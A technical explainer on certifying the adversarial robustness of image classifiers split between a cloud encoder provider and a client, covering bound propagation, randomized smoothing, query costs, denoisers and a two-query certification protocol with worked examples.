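# Privacy-preserving certified robustness for machine learning as a cloud service

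## What is being certified, and which parts must stay hidden?

Certified robustness methods produce certificates, which are proofs that a classifier will keep its predicted label for a particular input under any alteration smaller than a stated size. The usual methods for computing a certificate need the complete model and the input in one place. When a model runs partly on a cloud provider's servers and partly on a customer's machine, neither side has the complete model. Privacy-preserving certified robustness aims to let the two sides obtain certificates without revealing what they want to keep secret.

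### A clinic and its provider

A skin clinic might want software that sorts photographs of moles into "refer" and "leave". It has a few thousand labelled photographs, which is not much for training an image model from scratch, so it rents part of the model. A provider has already trained an *encoder* on a large collection of images. The encoder turns any image into a *feature vector*, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers that describes what the image contains. The clinic sends its photographs to the provider, gets feature vectors back, and trains its own small *downstream classifier* to turn each vector into a label. New patients' photographs later go through the provider's encoder and then the clinic's classifier.

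*REaaS* (Qu, Jia and Gong, 2023) calls this arrangement encoder as a service and names OpenAI's GPT-3 API and Clarifai's General Embedding API as commercial examples. The ordinary version is a features-only service, which returns only feature vectors.

The encoder f turns the photograph x into a feature vector f(x), and the downstream classifier g turns that vector into the label g(f(x)). Together the two networks form a single classifier, g∘f (read "g after f"), and the clinic cares about how this combined classifier behaves.

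An *adversarial example* for g∘f is a slightly altered input x + δ that receives a different label from x. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) reproduces the best-known example, in which invisible noise makes a network label a panda as a gibbon. Stronger attacks have broken many of the defences proposed against such inputs. Certification avoids this problem because it covers every alteration below a given size, including those nobody has thought of yet.

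That size is the *certified radius*, a number R such that g∘f(x + δ) = g∘f(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R. Here ‖δ‖₂ is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that a length of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, a hundred pixels by 25 levels each, or a thousand pixels by 8. If an attacker may shift every pixel at once, the guarantee covers a much smaller change to each. Qu and colleagues calculate this change by dividing the radius by the square root of the number of pixel values, so R = 0.5 on a 32-by-32 colour image covers a shift of just over two levels in every pixel value.

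A certified radius is usually smaller than the robust radius, which *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) defines as the distance from x to the nearest input that gets another label. For common kinds of network, computing the robust radius exactly is feasible only when the network is very small, so certification methods compute a number that is provably no larger. A photograph with a certified radius of 0.2 might have a robust radius of 0.6.

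The certificate also concerns only stability. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that it bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different label, whether or not the current label is right. If g∘f labels a photograph of a melanoma "leave", a large radius means only that it will give similar photographs the same wrong label.

### What each side wants to protect

The provider wants to keep the encoder's weights, the numbers set during training, secret. They cost money to produce, and anyone who obtains them can run the encoder without paying. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that open weights make stronger attacks possible and can leak information about the training data.

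That last reason applies to the clinic too, because it trained g on its patients. Zhong and colleagues describe a hospital that cannot publish a clinical model's weights because doing so might reveal protected health information and break US medical privacy law. The clinic may also regard g as a product of its own. The photographs also need protection. Qu and colleagues study services in which the client sends raw images to the server, and acknowledge that an untrustworthy provider could exploit this, especially with faces and medical images.

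So the clinic has to trust the provider not to pry. In a moderate version of this worry, the provider is what cryptographers call *semi-honest*, meaning it follows the agreed protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees. The provider, in turn, worries that the clinic could use the service's answers to train a copy of the encoder.

The clinic must also trust the provider to give true answers, because a scheme that hides every photograph from a semi-honest provider does not stop a provider from making up its numbers. This becomes a practical risk when the provider computes part of the certificate, as it does in a two-query service, which also converts a radius measured on the feature vector into one measured on the photograph. The provider has a reason to overstate the radii, since larger ones make its product look better, and the clinic has no direct way to check them.

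Each side's access to the models determines what it can compute. The clinic has *white-box access* to g, meaning it holds the weights, and *black-box access* to f, meaning it can only send inputs and see the outputs. The provider holds f and normally never sees g. The two main families of certification methods differ in which kind of access they require. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes verification and privacy as inherently in tension. This description fits bound propagation well but randomized smoothing less well, at least when it comes to keeping the weights private.

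### Bound propagation, which needs the weights

*Bound propagation* tracks how far a perturbation could move each neuron's value as it passes through the network layer by layer. The version that recurs in this field is CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). Many current verification tools build on it.

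A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, z, and then applies an activation function, most often the ReLU, which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The weighted sum is easy to bound, because a simple formula gives the largest and smallest values of a linear function within a given distance of a point. The ReLU is harder to bound because it bends at 0, so CROWN encloses it between two straight lines, one above and one below, over the interval that z can reach.

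Call that interval [l, u]. If l is at least 0, the ReLU just returns z and both lines coincide with it. If u is at most 0, the output is always 0. A gap opens only when the interval straddles zero. The upper line then joins the two end points of the ReLU:

upper line = u/(u − l) · (z − l)

The lower line is a·z, and any slope a between 0 and 1 is valid. CROWN sets a = 1 when u ≥ |l| and a = 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the line and the ReLU.

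The method next carries these lines backward. It starts at the output with the *margin*, the score of the predicted label minus the score of a rival. The margin is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. To find a lower bound for it, CROWN replaces each of those outputs with its lower line where the weight is positive and with its upper line where the weight is negative, since multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. What remains is linear in that layer's z values. Those are themselves weighted sums of the layer before, so CROWN substitutes them in and repeats the step until it reaches the image:

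margin ≥ A·x + c

Within distance ε of the original image x₀, the right-hand side cannot fall below A·x₀ + c − ε‖A‖₂. If this number is positive for every rival label, no perturbation up to size ε can change the prediction. CROWN gets the intervals [l, u] by applying the same procedure to the earlier layers first. To turn the yes-or-no test into a radius, CROWN runs a binary search over ε.

In a one-neuron example with ε = 0.4, the image has two pixels, x₀ = (0.5, 0.25), and the neuron computes z = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 1.5, so z = 1 at x₀.

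- The weight vector (3, 4) has length 5, so z can move by 0.4 × 5 = 2 in either direction. That gives l = −1 and u = 3.
- The upper line is 0.75(z + 1). The lower line is z, because 3 is larger than 1.
- Let h be the neuron's output, and suppose that the margin of "refer" over "leave" is 4 − h. The weight on h is negative, so the upper line applies: margin ≥ 4 − 0.75(z + 1) = 3.25 − 0.75z.
- Substituting for z gives margin ≥ 4.375 − 2.25x₁ − 3x₂, which equals 2.5 at x₀.
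- The vector (2.25, 3) has length 3.75, so within the ball the margin stays at or above 2.5 − 0.4 × 3.75 = 1.

The result is positive, and the label remains "refer". A binary search would raise ε to 0.6, which in this case is also the true distance at which the label changes.

CROWN's linear bounds are not always tight. If the margin were 0.5 + h, it would never drop below 0.5, because h is never negative, so no perturbation could change the label. But CROWN would replace h with its lower line z, and its bound would reach zero at ε = 0.3. The certified radius would therefore be 0.3, although the true radius would be unlimited. In a deep network, this looseness builds up from layer to layer.

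Now suppose the neuron belongs to the provider's encoder and the margin to the clinic's classifier. The clinic needs the numbers 3, 4 and −1.5 to find the interval, the slope of the line and the length of the vector, but has none of them. The provider has all three but does not know whether the clinic gives h a positive or a negative weight, so it cannot tell which line to use. This is why, as Qu and colleagues note, a client of a features-only service cannot apply bound propagation to g∘f.

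Bound propagation requires the model's weights, but its guarantee is deterministic, so the radius is correct barring a bug or a rounding error. It is also fairly quick on networks of modest size. Zhang and colleagues certified networks with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute each on a single processor core. However, the radii were small, with an average bound of 0.075 in Euclidean length on a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. The computation required grows with the square of the number of layers and the cube of the number of neurons per layer, and Cullen and colleagues still regard the approach as infeasible for complex architectures or high-dimensional data.

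### Randomized smoothing, which needs only the outputs

*Randomized smoothing* does not need the weights because it certifies a different classifier from g∘f, called the *smoothed classifier*. To get this classifier's prediction, the clinic makes many copies of the photograph, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of each copy, and runs the copies through g∘f. The prediction is the label returned most often.

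A vote of this kind is stable because the noisy copies of x and the noisy copies of a nearby image x + δ largely overlap. If "refer" wins by a wide margin around x, it cannot lose around x + δ unless δ is large. Cohen and colleagues worked out how large. Suppose that g∘f returns the top label on noisy copies of x with probability at least p. Among all the classifiers of which this is true, the most fragile one has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Moving from x to x + δ lowers its probability of returning the top label to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. That value stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than

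R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

and this is the certified radius. They also proved that the formula is tight: from p alone, nobody can certify a larger one.

Computing the true probability would take infinitely many noisy copies, so the clinic estimates it from a sample. The p in the formula is a lower confidence bound, a value that the true probability exceeds with a confidence chosen in advance. Suppose σ = 0.5 and 90,000 of 100,000 noisy copies are classified as "refer". At 99.9% confidence, p is about 0.897, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.26 and R is about 0.63. If the clinic had used only 100 copies and 90 were classified as "refer", p would be about 0.775 and R about 0.38. The share of votes is 90% in both cases, and R is smaller in the second only because a smaller sample leaves more uncertainty about the true probability.

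Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all n copies agree, p cannot exceed α^(1/n), where α is the permitted chance of error. With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, the radius is at most about 3.8σ, or 1.9 in this example. If p is one half or less, the formula gives no radius and the procedure abstains. A version that also uses the runner-up's probability can sometimes certify a radius then, as *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains, but with only two labels it makes no difference.

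The classifier's outputs are enough for certification because the theorem holds for any classifier applied to the noisy inputs. That classifier can be a single network of any size or design, or two networks run in different places. The clinic only has to count labels, so a service that returns only features is enough, though it requires one query for every noisy copy.

Unlike CROWN's guarantee, this one can fail by chance, because an unlucky sample can make p too high and the radius false. With α = 0.001, the setting that Cohen and colleagues use, the chance of this is at most 0.1% for each certificate, so a clinic that certifies a thousand photographs can expect at most one false radius on average.

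The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, so the clinic must also use the vote for its everyday predictions, instead of g∘f on the clean photograph. Voting alone takes much less computation than certifying. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds for a prediction from 100 copies and 110 seconds for a certificate, although with so few copies the vote was too close to give an answer 12% of the time. Noise also lowers accuracy. With σ = 0.25, their ImageNet classifier was right on 67% of images and certifiably right at radius 0.5 on 49%. To certify a radius of 3.0 they needed σ = 1.0, and the classifier was then right on 44% of images and certifiably right at that radius on 12%. Even these results depend on training the network with noisy images, which the clinic can do for g but not for an encoder it does not own.

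### Scores for a whole test set

A radius describes one input. To compare methods, researchers need a figure for a whole test set, and two are in common use.

*Certified accuracy* at radius r is the share of test inputs that receive the right label with a certified radius of at least r. Wrong labels and abstentions both count as failures. Certified accuracy is close to ordinary accuracy at r = 0 and falls as r grows. Plotting it against r shows how much accuracy is left against an attacker of each strength.

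The *average certified radius* (ACR) summarizes the certified accuracy curve as one number, the area under it. This equals the mean certified radius over the test set, with misclassified inputs counted as zero. If a classifier labels eight of ten images correctly and the radii for those eight average 0.5, its ACR is 0.4.

Papers differ on how misclassified inputs count toward ACR. Zhai and colleagues set the radius of a misclassified input to zero. Zhang and colleagues skip such images when they average their bounds, which would give 0.5 in the example above and would raise a classifier's score for getting its least stable images wrong. Qu and colleagues describe ACR as an average over correctly classified inputs, but their appendix equates it with the area under the curve, and the two descriptions agree only if errors count as zeros. *RRISE* (2026) reports an average radius for borderline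 inputs alone, while *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) uses "ACR" for a form of certified accuracy. ACR figures from different papers can be compared only after checking how each was computed.

ACR has a deeper problem even when everyone computes it the same way. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, show that it heavily favours easy inputs. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image increases its radius from 2.3σ to 3.0σ. That adds as much to the average as raising p from 0 to 0.76 on another image, though only the second change would give a patient the right label instead of a wrong one. They also compare two classifiers on a balanced data set with two labels and σ = 1. One always returns the same label, so it is wrong on half of the inputs. The other returns the right label on 90% of the noisy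 copies of every input, so its vote is nearly always right.

| Noisy copies per input | ACR, same label every time | ACR, right on 90% of noisy copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The useless classifier is ahead at 50 copies, behind at 100, and ahead again from 200 on. Sun and colleagues conclude that the field should stop using ACR for randomized smoothing. Qu and colleagues nonetheless report most of their results in ACR, so it would be safer for the clinic to ask for the certified accuracy at a radius it cares about.

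## What can a client certify if the service returns only feature vectors?

If the service returns only feature vectors, the clinic can run bound propagation on its own classifier g, because it holds g's weights. This gives a feature-space radius, the distance the feature vector can move before the label changes. If the radius is 2.0 for some photograph, the clinic still does not know how large a change to the photograph would move the vector that far. More queries cannot determine this, because any finite set of answers is consistent with an encoder that varies gently around every photograph the clinic has tried but jumps at one it has not. Certifying g∘f by bound propagation requires computing with the encoder's weights.

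Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because the noise makes the vote stable whatever the encoder does. If f jumps at a few isolated images, hardly any noisy copies land on them and the vote barely changes.

### Certifying a photograph by queries alone

The clinic sends N noisy copies of the photograph to the service, runs g on each returned feature vector and counts the labels itself. It can then compute the lower confidence bound p, which is the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters N_y and N − N_y + 1, where α is the permitted chance of error and N_y is the number of votes for the winning label. The clinic should pick the winning label from a separate small sample, so that it doesn't use the same votes to choose the label and to measure its support.

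The provider never receives g, the labels, the vote counts or the radius, but it can recover the photograph by averaging out the noise in the copies it receives.

### Queries, time and traffic

Qu and colleagues measured the overhead with a small encoder of four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, which returns 256 numbers for each 32-by-32 colour image. They trained g for 25 epochs, or passes over the training set. Every epoch needs new noise on every image, so each training image requires 25 queries. A clinic with 3,000 photographs would have to send 75,000 queries, but only once.

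With N = 100,000, their usual setting, certifying one image takes more queries than the clinic's whole training run, and it took the server about 73 seconds. At that rate, certifying the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 would take a billion queries and eight and a half days. Server time also grows in proportion to the encoder's parameter count, and commercial encoders are much larger than this one.

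A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values. At 4 bytes each, they take up 12,288 bytes, so the client uploads about 1.2 GB to send 100,000 noisy copies. It downloads another 0.1 GB of feature vectors. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for larger encoders, the upload would be 60 GB per image.

The clinic could cut the upload to a quarter of its size by rounding each noisy pixel value to one byte before sending it. The certificate would remain valid as long as the clinic treats the rounding as part of the classifier, because the smoothing theorem holds for any classifier. Rounding might reduce accuracy somewhat, and it would not change the number of queries or the server time.

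### How far can the clinic reduce N?

Sending fewer copies reduces queries, time and traffic, but it also lowers the largest radius the clinic can certify from N copies. That maximum is σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)), and the clinic reaches it only when all N copies are assigned the same class.

Most photographs fall short of that limit, so the average loss has to be measured or estimated from a model of how p varies. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) derive an approximate law in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*. With N copies, the average radius is about 1 − 1.64z/√N times its value with infinitely many copies, where z is 3.29 for α = 0.001. The law assumes that the winning label's probability is above 0.7 on nearly all inputs. The table compares its predictions with the ACR that Qu and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 with a features-only service.

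| Copies per image | Largest possible radius | Upload | Measured ACR | Share of the ACR at 100,000 | Share the law predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5σ | 1.2 MB | 0.091 | 58% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 2.5σ | 12 MB | 0.132 | 84% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 3.2σ | 123 MB | 0.148 | 94% | 96% |
| 100,000 | 3.8σ | 1.2 GB | 0.157 | 100% | 100% |

The law fits well except at 100 copies, where it is too pessimistic. Seferis and colleagues saw the same deviation on LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images. Using 100 copies instead of 10,000 roughly halved the radius but lowered certified accuracy, averaged over radii, by only about 15%.

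N = 100 is a poor choice for a clinic that wants large radii. N = 10,000 lowers the ACR by only 6% and needs a tenth of the queries that N = 100,000 does, but that is still 10,000 queries for one photograph. The radii are also small, since an ACR of 0.157, spread evenly over every pixel value of a 32-by-32 image, covers a shift of less than one brightness level out of 255 in each value.

A clinic that cares about only one fixed radius can sometimes use far fewer noisy copies. At α = 0.001, certifying a radius of σ takes 40 copies that all receive the same label, 2σ takes 301, and 3σ takes 5,114. The clinic has to fix the number in advance or use a statistical test designed for early stopping, because querying until the result looks good raises the real chance of a false certificate above α. The clinic could also raise σ, which increases every radius in the table, but more noise causes more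 wrong labels.

### Noise and the frozen encoder

The clinic can cut its training queries from 25 per image to one by training g on the feature vectors of clean photographs. When Qu and colleagues tried this, the ACR fell from 0.157 to 0.106 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.226 to 0.155 on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. This doesn't look worthwhile for the clinic, since it would lose about a third of the ACR to avoid fewer queries than a single certificate takes.

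Training g with noise has limited benefit because the encoder itself was not trained on noisy photographs. *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2022) studied this with CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained on 400 million images with captions. It compared training a single new layer on top of the frozen encoder with fine-tuning the encoder as well. For randomized smoothing, fine-tuning gave much larger certified radii and much higher accuracy.

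On STL10, which has only 5,000 labelled training images, the fine-tuned encoder reached an average radius of 1.48 over correctly classified images, compared with 0.63 for a network trained from scratch, both at 61% accuracy. A good encoder can therefore more than double the average radius, but a client that receives only features cannot fine-tune the encoder to get that gain.

### Putting a denoiser in front of the encoder

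The clinic can instead remove most of the noise before the image reaches the encoder. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) places a denoiser D, a network that turns a noisy image into a cleaner one, in front of an unchanged classifier. The clinic would run D on its own machine, after adding the noise and before sending the copy. The smoothing theorem then applies to g∘f∘D because it is also a classifier. D only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the clinic added, not recognize or undo an attacker's perturbation.

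The simplest way to train D is to minimize the squared difference between its output and the clean image. Salman and colleagues got better results by training D to preserve the label that the classifier gives to the clean image. This requires gradients through the classifier, which a black-box client cannot compute, so for that case they trained D against other, publicly available classifiers and found that it transferred. Their certified accuracies on ImageNet at radius 0.5, with a standard 50-layer network, were:

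- 4% without a denoiser
- 31% with a denoiser trained on substitute classifiers
- 33% with a denoiser trained on the network itself
- 52% for a network trained on noisy images from the start

Lack of access to the weights cost only two points here. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25 it cost more, with 45% against 56%.

A denoiser also reduces the training queries to one per image, because g can learn from clean feature vectors, but it does not reduce N. Qu and colleagues object that a client with little data would struggle to train a denoiser.

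#### Diffusion models as denoisers

Diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators, largely answer that objection because other people have already trained them to remove Gaussian noise. During training, a diffusion model receives √a·x + √(1 − a)·noise, where a sets the noise level, and learns to recover x. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) choose a so that (1 − a)/a = σ². Multiplying a noisy copy by √a then gives exactly the kind of input the model was trained on, and one pass through the model denoises it. This takes far less computation than generating a picture from scratch, which needs hundreds of passes. A single pass also denoised more accurately than multiple passes, probably because every further step adds new noise and destroys information about the image.

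Carlini and colleagues certified 71% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 using a public diffusion model and a public classifier, without retraining either. The best earlier method certified 57%. The advantage disappears at large radii, and at radius 3.0 they certified 13%, against 23% for the best earlier method.

The difficulty for a features-only client is where to run the denoiser. The denoiser had 552 million parameters and the classifier had 305 million, so the clinic would have to run a larger model locally than the one it rented. On CIFAR-10, smaller versions of the two models together processed 825 images per second on one data-centre GPU, which is about two minutes for 100,000 copies. A clinic with such a GPU could run an open encoder itself and would then have white-box access to everything.

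The provider could run the denoiser instead. Salman and colleagues suggest that providers offer robust versions of their services this way, without changing the underlying model. The clinic would tell the provider which σ it uses and otherwise proceed as before. However, with models the size of the ImageNet ones, each query would pass through nearly three times as many parameters.

A denoiser trained on everyday photographs may also do badly on images of skin. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) adapts a text-to-image model to a task using a few synthetic images it generates itself. Applied to CLIP, this method outperformed earlier approaches that used the full training data. Whether it would help the clinic depends on how well the text-to-image model can generate realistic images of moles.

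#### What denoising does to the feature vectors

Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Classification*, tested an arrangement close to the clinic's. They put a diffusion denoiser in front of DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, and trained small downstream models on its feature vectors. Strong denoising lowered accuracy on clean images from 95% to 81% with the smallest version of the encoder and from 98% to 83% with the largest. The cosine similarity between an image's feature vectors before and after strong denoising was only 0.5 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction. Light denoising left accuracy on clean images intact, but one of the attacks tested still reduced accuracy to 2%.

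These figures concern attacks and single denoised images, so they do not translate directly into certified accuracy. A vote over many copies might recover some of the loss. Training g on the vectors of denoised images might also help, but it would again require one query per image per epoch. Still, the figures suggest that a good ImageNet result will not necessarily hold for a classifier built on someone else's features.

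Later methods differ in how much computation they need. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the denoising to each image and improves both certified and ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, but it returns to a long sequence of denoising steps. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) certifies with a fraction of the computation that the diffusion methods use, but it trains the image model itself to handle noise, which only the provider could do to its encoder.

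### Recent attempts to cut the number of queries

Smoothing still took thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes per image in 2026, according to *LipNeXt* (2026). A forward pass is one run of the network on one input, so for the clinic each pass means one query. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* uses better statistics to get modestly larger radii from the same 10,000 copies, but only when there are more than two labels.

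*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces the noisy copies with one forward pass and a calculation. The method treats the feature extractor as linear near the photograph, works out how the pixel noise would spread the class scores, and approximates the resulting class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, which takes little computation to sample. Certification became nearly ten times faster on ordinary hardware and up to 494 times faster on small devices.

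The calculation needs the Jacobian, a table of how fast each feature changes with each pixel value, which a features-only service does not return. The clinic could estimate it by changing one pixel value at a time, but this would take 3,072 extra queries for a 32-by-32 image and 150,528 for a 224-by-224 image, canceling much or all of the saving. The guarantee is also less rigorous than ordinary smoothing's, because the confidence interval covers the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution but not any mismatch between that distribution and the real votes, which depends on the approximations.

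*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's outputs, so the clinic could use it. The clinic would first collect a few hundred unlabelled photographs typical of those it expects and run the full smoothing certificate on each at a chosen radius r. It would then make one noisy copy of each photograph and record the score that g gives to the predicted label. Next, it would set a threshold high enough to exclude all but a few of the photographs that failed the full certificate. A new photograph would pass if a single noisy copy of it scored above the threshold.

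On ImageNet at r = 0.14, this method certified 56% of images, compared with 70% for full smoothing. It used 51 forward passes per image instead of 2,000, and 50 of the 51 were used to choose the label. At r = 0.5, it certified 29%, compared with 55% for full smoothing. When Zargarbashi and colleagues also ran the full certificate on the rejected images, they certified 72% at r = 0.14, using an average of 829 passes.

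The radius matters so much because an attacker can also raise the single copy's score. To keep false approvals below 5% under attack, the calibration has to meet a stricter target of Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ). With σ = 0.5, the target is 2.7% at r = 0.14, 0.4% at r = 0.5 and 0.08% at r = 0.75. A few hundred photographs cannot establish an error rate as low as 0.08%, and the standard version of the method gives no result at r = 0.75.

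The clinic gives up the guarantee for each individual photograph. The 5% is an average over all photographs, and Zargarbashi and colleagues warn that the rate can be higher in rare classes. If 2% of the clinic's photographs show melanomas, the guarantee could hold even if an attacker could change the label of every one of them and still get it approved. The researchers propose the method for uses that can tolerate such errors, such as auditing large data sets or deciding which inputs need the more computationally demanding certificate.

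### Commercial services

The commercial services that Qu and colleagues cited as examples in 2023, from OpenAI and Clarifai, return only feature vectors. According to them, such providers train the encoder without considering how robust their clients' classifiers will be, so any guarantee has to come from the client.

Salman and colleagues showed that an outsider can supply one. They certified predictions from the image-labelling services of Microsoft Azure, Google, Amazon and Clarifai without knowing anything about the models, and believed this to be the first certifiable defence for an online service. These services returned labels instead of feature vectors, but the procedure is the same once g supplies the labels. The budget limited the test to 100 images with 100 noisy copies each, at σ = 0.25. At α = 0.001, such a test cannot certify a radius above 0.38. Each run through a service took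 10,000 queries, a tenth of what Qu and colleagues use for a single image.

OpenAI's GPT-3 service takes text, which can't be smoothed with Gaussian noise but can be smoothed with other kinds. Zargarbashi and colleagues report a smoothed classifier of news articles that was certifiably stable on 89% of articles against one edited token (a word or piece of a word), but on only 15% against five. That classifier was trained on noisy text throughout, whereas a client renting a text encoder could train only its own part of the model that way.

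## How can the server and the client each certify their own part?

The provider has the encoder's weights, so it can convert a feature-space radius into an input-space radius, which a client that receives only features cannot do. In the two-query service that Qu and colleagues designed, the clinic sends a photograph and its feature-space radius R_F, and the server returns an input-space radius R. Each side certifies the network it owns without sending its weights to the other.

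### The exchange

The procedure for one photograph x has three steps:

1. The clinic sends x and receives the feature vector v = f(x).
2. On its own machine, the clinic certifies its classifier g at v. The result is R_F, a distance that v can move in any direction without changing the label.
3. The clinic sends x and R_F. The server returns R, chosen so that no change to the photograph smaller than R can move the feature vector by R_F or more.

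The clinic can use any certification method in step 2. If g is linear and has two labels, R_F is the distance from v to the decision boundary, which is the margin divided by the length of the weight vector. If g is a small network, the clinic can run CROWN on it.

Randomized smoothing also works, but the clinic now adds the noise to 100,000 copies of the feature vector rather than of the photograph. The copies stay on the clinic's machine, and g is small. In the experiments, it had two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, or about 134,000 weights. The clinic trains g in the same way, sending one query per training photograph and adding fresh noise to the stored feature vector in every epoch.

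Each test photograph takes two queries, whichever method the clinic chooses. For a 32-by-32 colour image, the clinic uploads about 25 KB, compared with 1.2 GB for smoothing through a features-only service.

If the clinic's photographs are not the size the encoder expects, the server rescales them by bilinear interpolation. Because this operation is linear, the server can treat it as an extra first layer of the encoder and certify the two together, so R still refers to the clinic's original photograph.

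### Why the two guarantees combine

The clinic knows that g(v + η) = g(v) for every η with ‖η‖₂ < R_F. The server guarantees that ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ < R_F for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R.

Now take any change δ to the photograph that is shorter than R, and let η = f(x + δ) − f(x) be the resulting change to the feature vector. By the server's guarantee, η is shorter than R_F. By the clinic's guarantee, g then gives the same label:

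g(f(x + δ)) = g(v + η) = g(v) = g(f(x))

So R is a certified radius for g∘f, which is what the clinic wanted.

The proof does not depend on how either side found its number, so the provider could switch to a better method without the clinic changing anything. If the clinic uses smoothing, the smoothed classifier replaces g, and the certificate is false with probability at most α. All of that risk comes from the clinic's sampling, since the server's part is deterministic.

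### How the server computes R

The server wants the largest safe radius, which is the solution to a constrained maximization:

R = max r, subject to max ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ < R_F over all δ with ‖δ‖₂ < r

The constraint depends on how far the worst change of size r could move the feature vector. Finding that distance exactly takes far too much computation for a neural network, so the server calculates an upper bound on it and checks whether the bound is below R_F.

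To get the bound, the server applies the CROWN method of Zhang and colleagues to each feature separately, with the feature in place of the margin. For feature i and changes up to size r, this gives a linear lower bound A_i·x + a_i and a linear upper bound B_i·x + b_i. Their extremes over the ball limit how far the feature can fall or rise:

L_i = A_i·x + a_i − r‖A_i‖₂ − f_i(x)

U_i = B_i·x + b_i + r‖B_i‖₂ − f_i(x)

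The change in feature i lies between L_i and U_i, so its square is at most max(L_i², U_i²). Adding these up over all the features bounds the movement of the whole vector. The server accepts r if

√(Σ max(L_i², U_i²)) < R_F

A binary search then looks for the largest r that passes. It starts with the interval from 0 to 10 and tests the midpoint. If the midpoint passes, the search continues in the upper half, and otherwise in the lower half. It stops when the interval is no wider than 0.001, which takes 14 rounds, and returns the lower end. Qu and colleagues report that a much finer search would change the ACR by less than 0.001.

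The answer is safe because the lower end is always either 0 or a radius that has passed the test, and passing proves that the constraint holds. A radius that fails may still be safe, in which case the search moves down unnecessarily and R is smaller than it could have been.

### Why R may be too small

Part of the loss occurs because CROWN's bounds are loose in deep networks. Qu and colleagues prove that the bounds on each feature are tight if the encoder is a single linear layer.

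The test loses more when it combines the features, because it assumes that every feature moves as far as it can at the same time. In fact, the change that moves one feature most may hardly affect another. Consider a linear encoder whose 256 features respond to 256 mutually perpendicular changes, each with strength 1. A change of size r can move the feature vector by at most r. But each feature can move by r, so the test computes a bound of √256 · r = 16r, and the server returns a radius 16 times smaller than necessary. This step would lose nothing if all the features responded to the same change.

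There would be a loss even if the server solved its maximization perfectly. R_F measures how far v can move in the direction most dangerous for the clinic's classifier. The server doesn't know that direction, so it has to consider the one in which the encoder moves v the most. The certificate assumes that these two directions are the same, but they often differ.

### A worked example

A made-up example with two pixels and two features shows how large these losses can be. The encoder doubles the first pixel value and halves the second, so f(x) = (2x₁, 0.5x₂). At x = (1, 1), the feature vector is v = (2, 0.5). The clinic's classifier gives the label "refer" if v₁ + v₂ − 1 is positive and "leave" if it is negative. For this input, v₁ + v₂ − 1 = 1.5, so the label is "refer". The weight vector (1, 1) has length √2, so R_F = 1.5/√2 ≈ 1.061.

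The clinic sends x and 1.061. A change of size r can move the first feature by up to 2r and the second by up to 0.5r, and CROWN finds these limits exactly because the encoder is linear. The server's test is therefore √(4r² + 0.25r²) = 2.062r < 1.061. The search tries r = 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625, which all fail. Then 0.3125 and 0.469 pass, 0.547 fails, and after seven more rounds the server returns R = 0.514.

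How much larger could the radius be?

- **An exact solution of the server's problem.** The encoder moves v furthest when only the first pixel changes, and then by 2r. That gives R = 1.061/2 = 0.530.
- **A range for each feature.** Suppose the server returned the limits 2 ± 2r and 0.5 ± 0.5r instead of a radius. The clinic could calculate that v₁ + v₂ − 1 never falls below 1.5 − 2.5r, which is positive up to r = 0.600.
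- **The linear bounds themselves.** If the server returned 2x₁ and 0.5x₂, the clinic could substitute them into its classifier and get 2x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 1. This equals 1.5 at x, and its weight vector has length 2.062, so the radius is 1.5/2.062 = 0.728.

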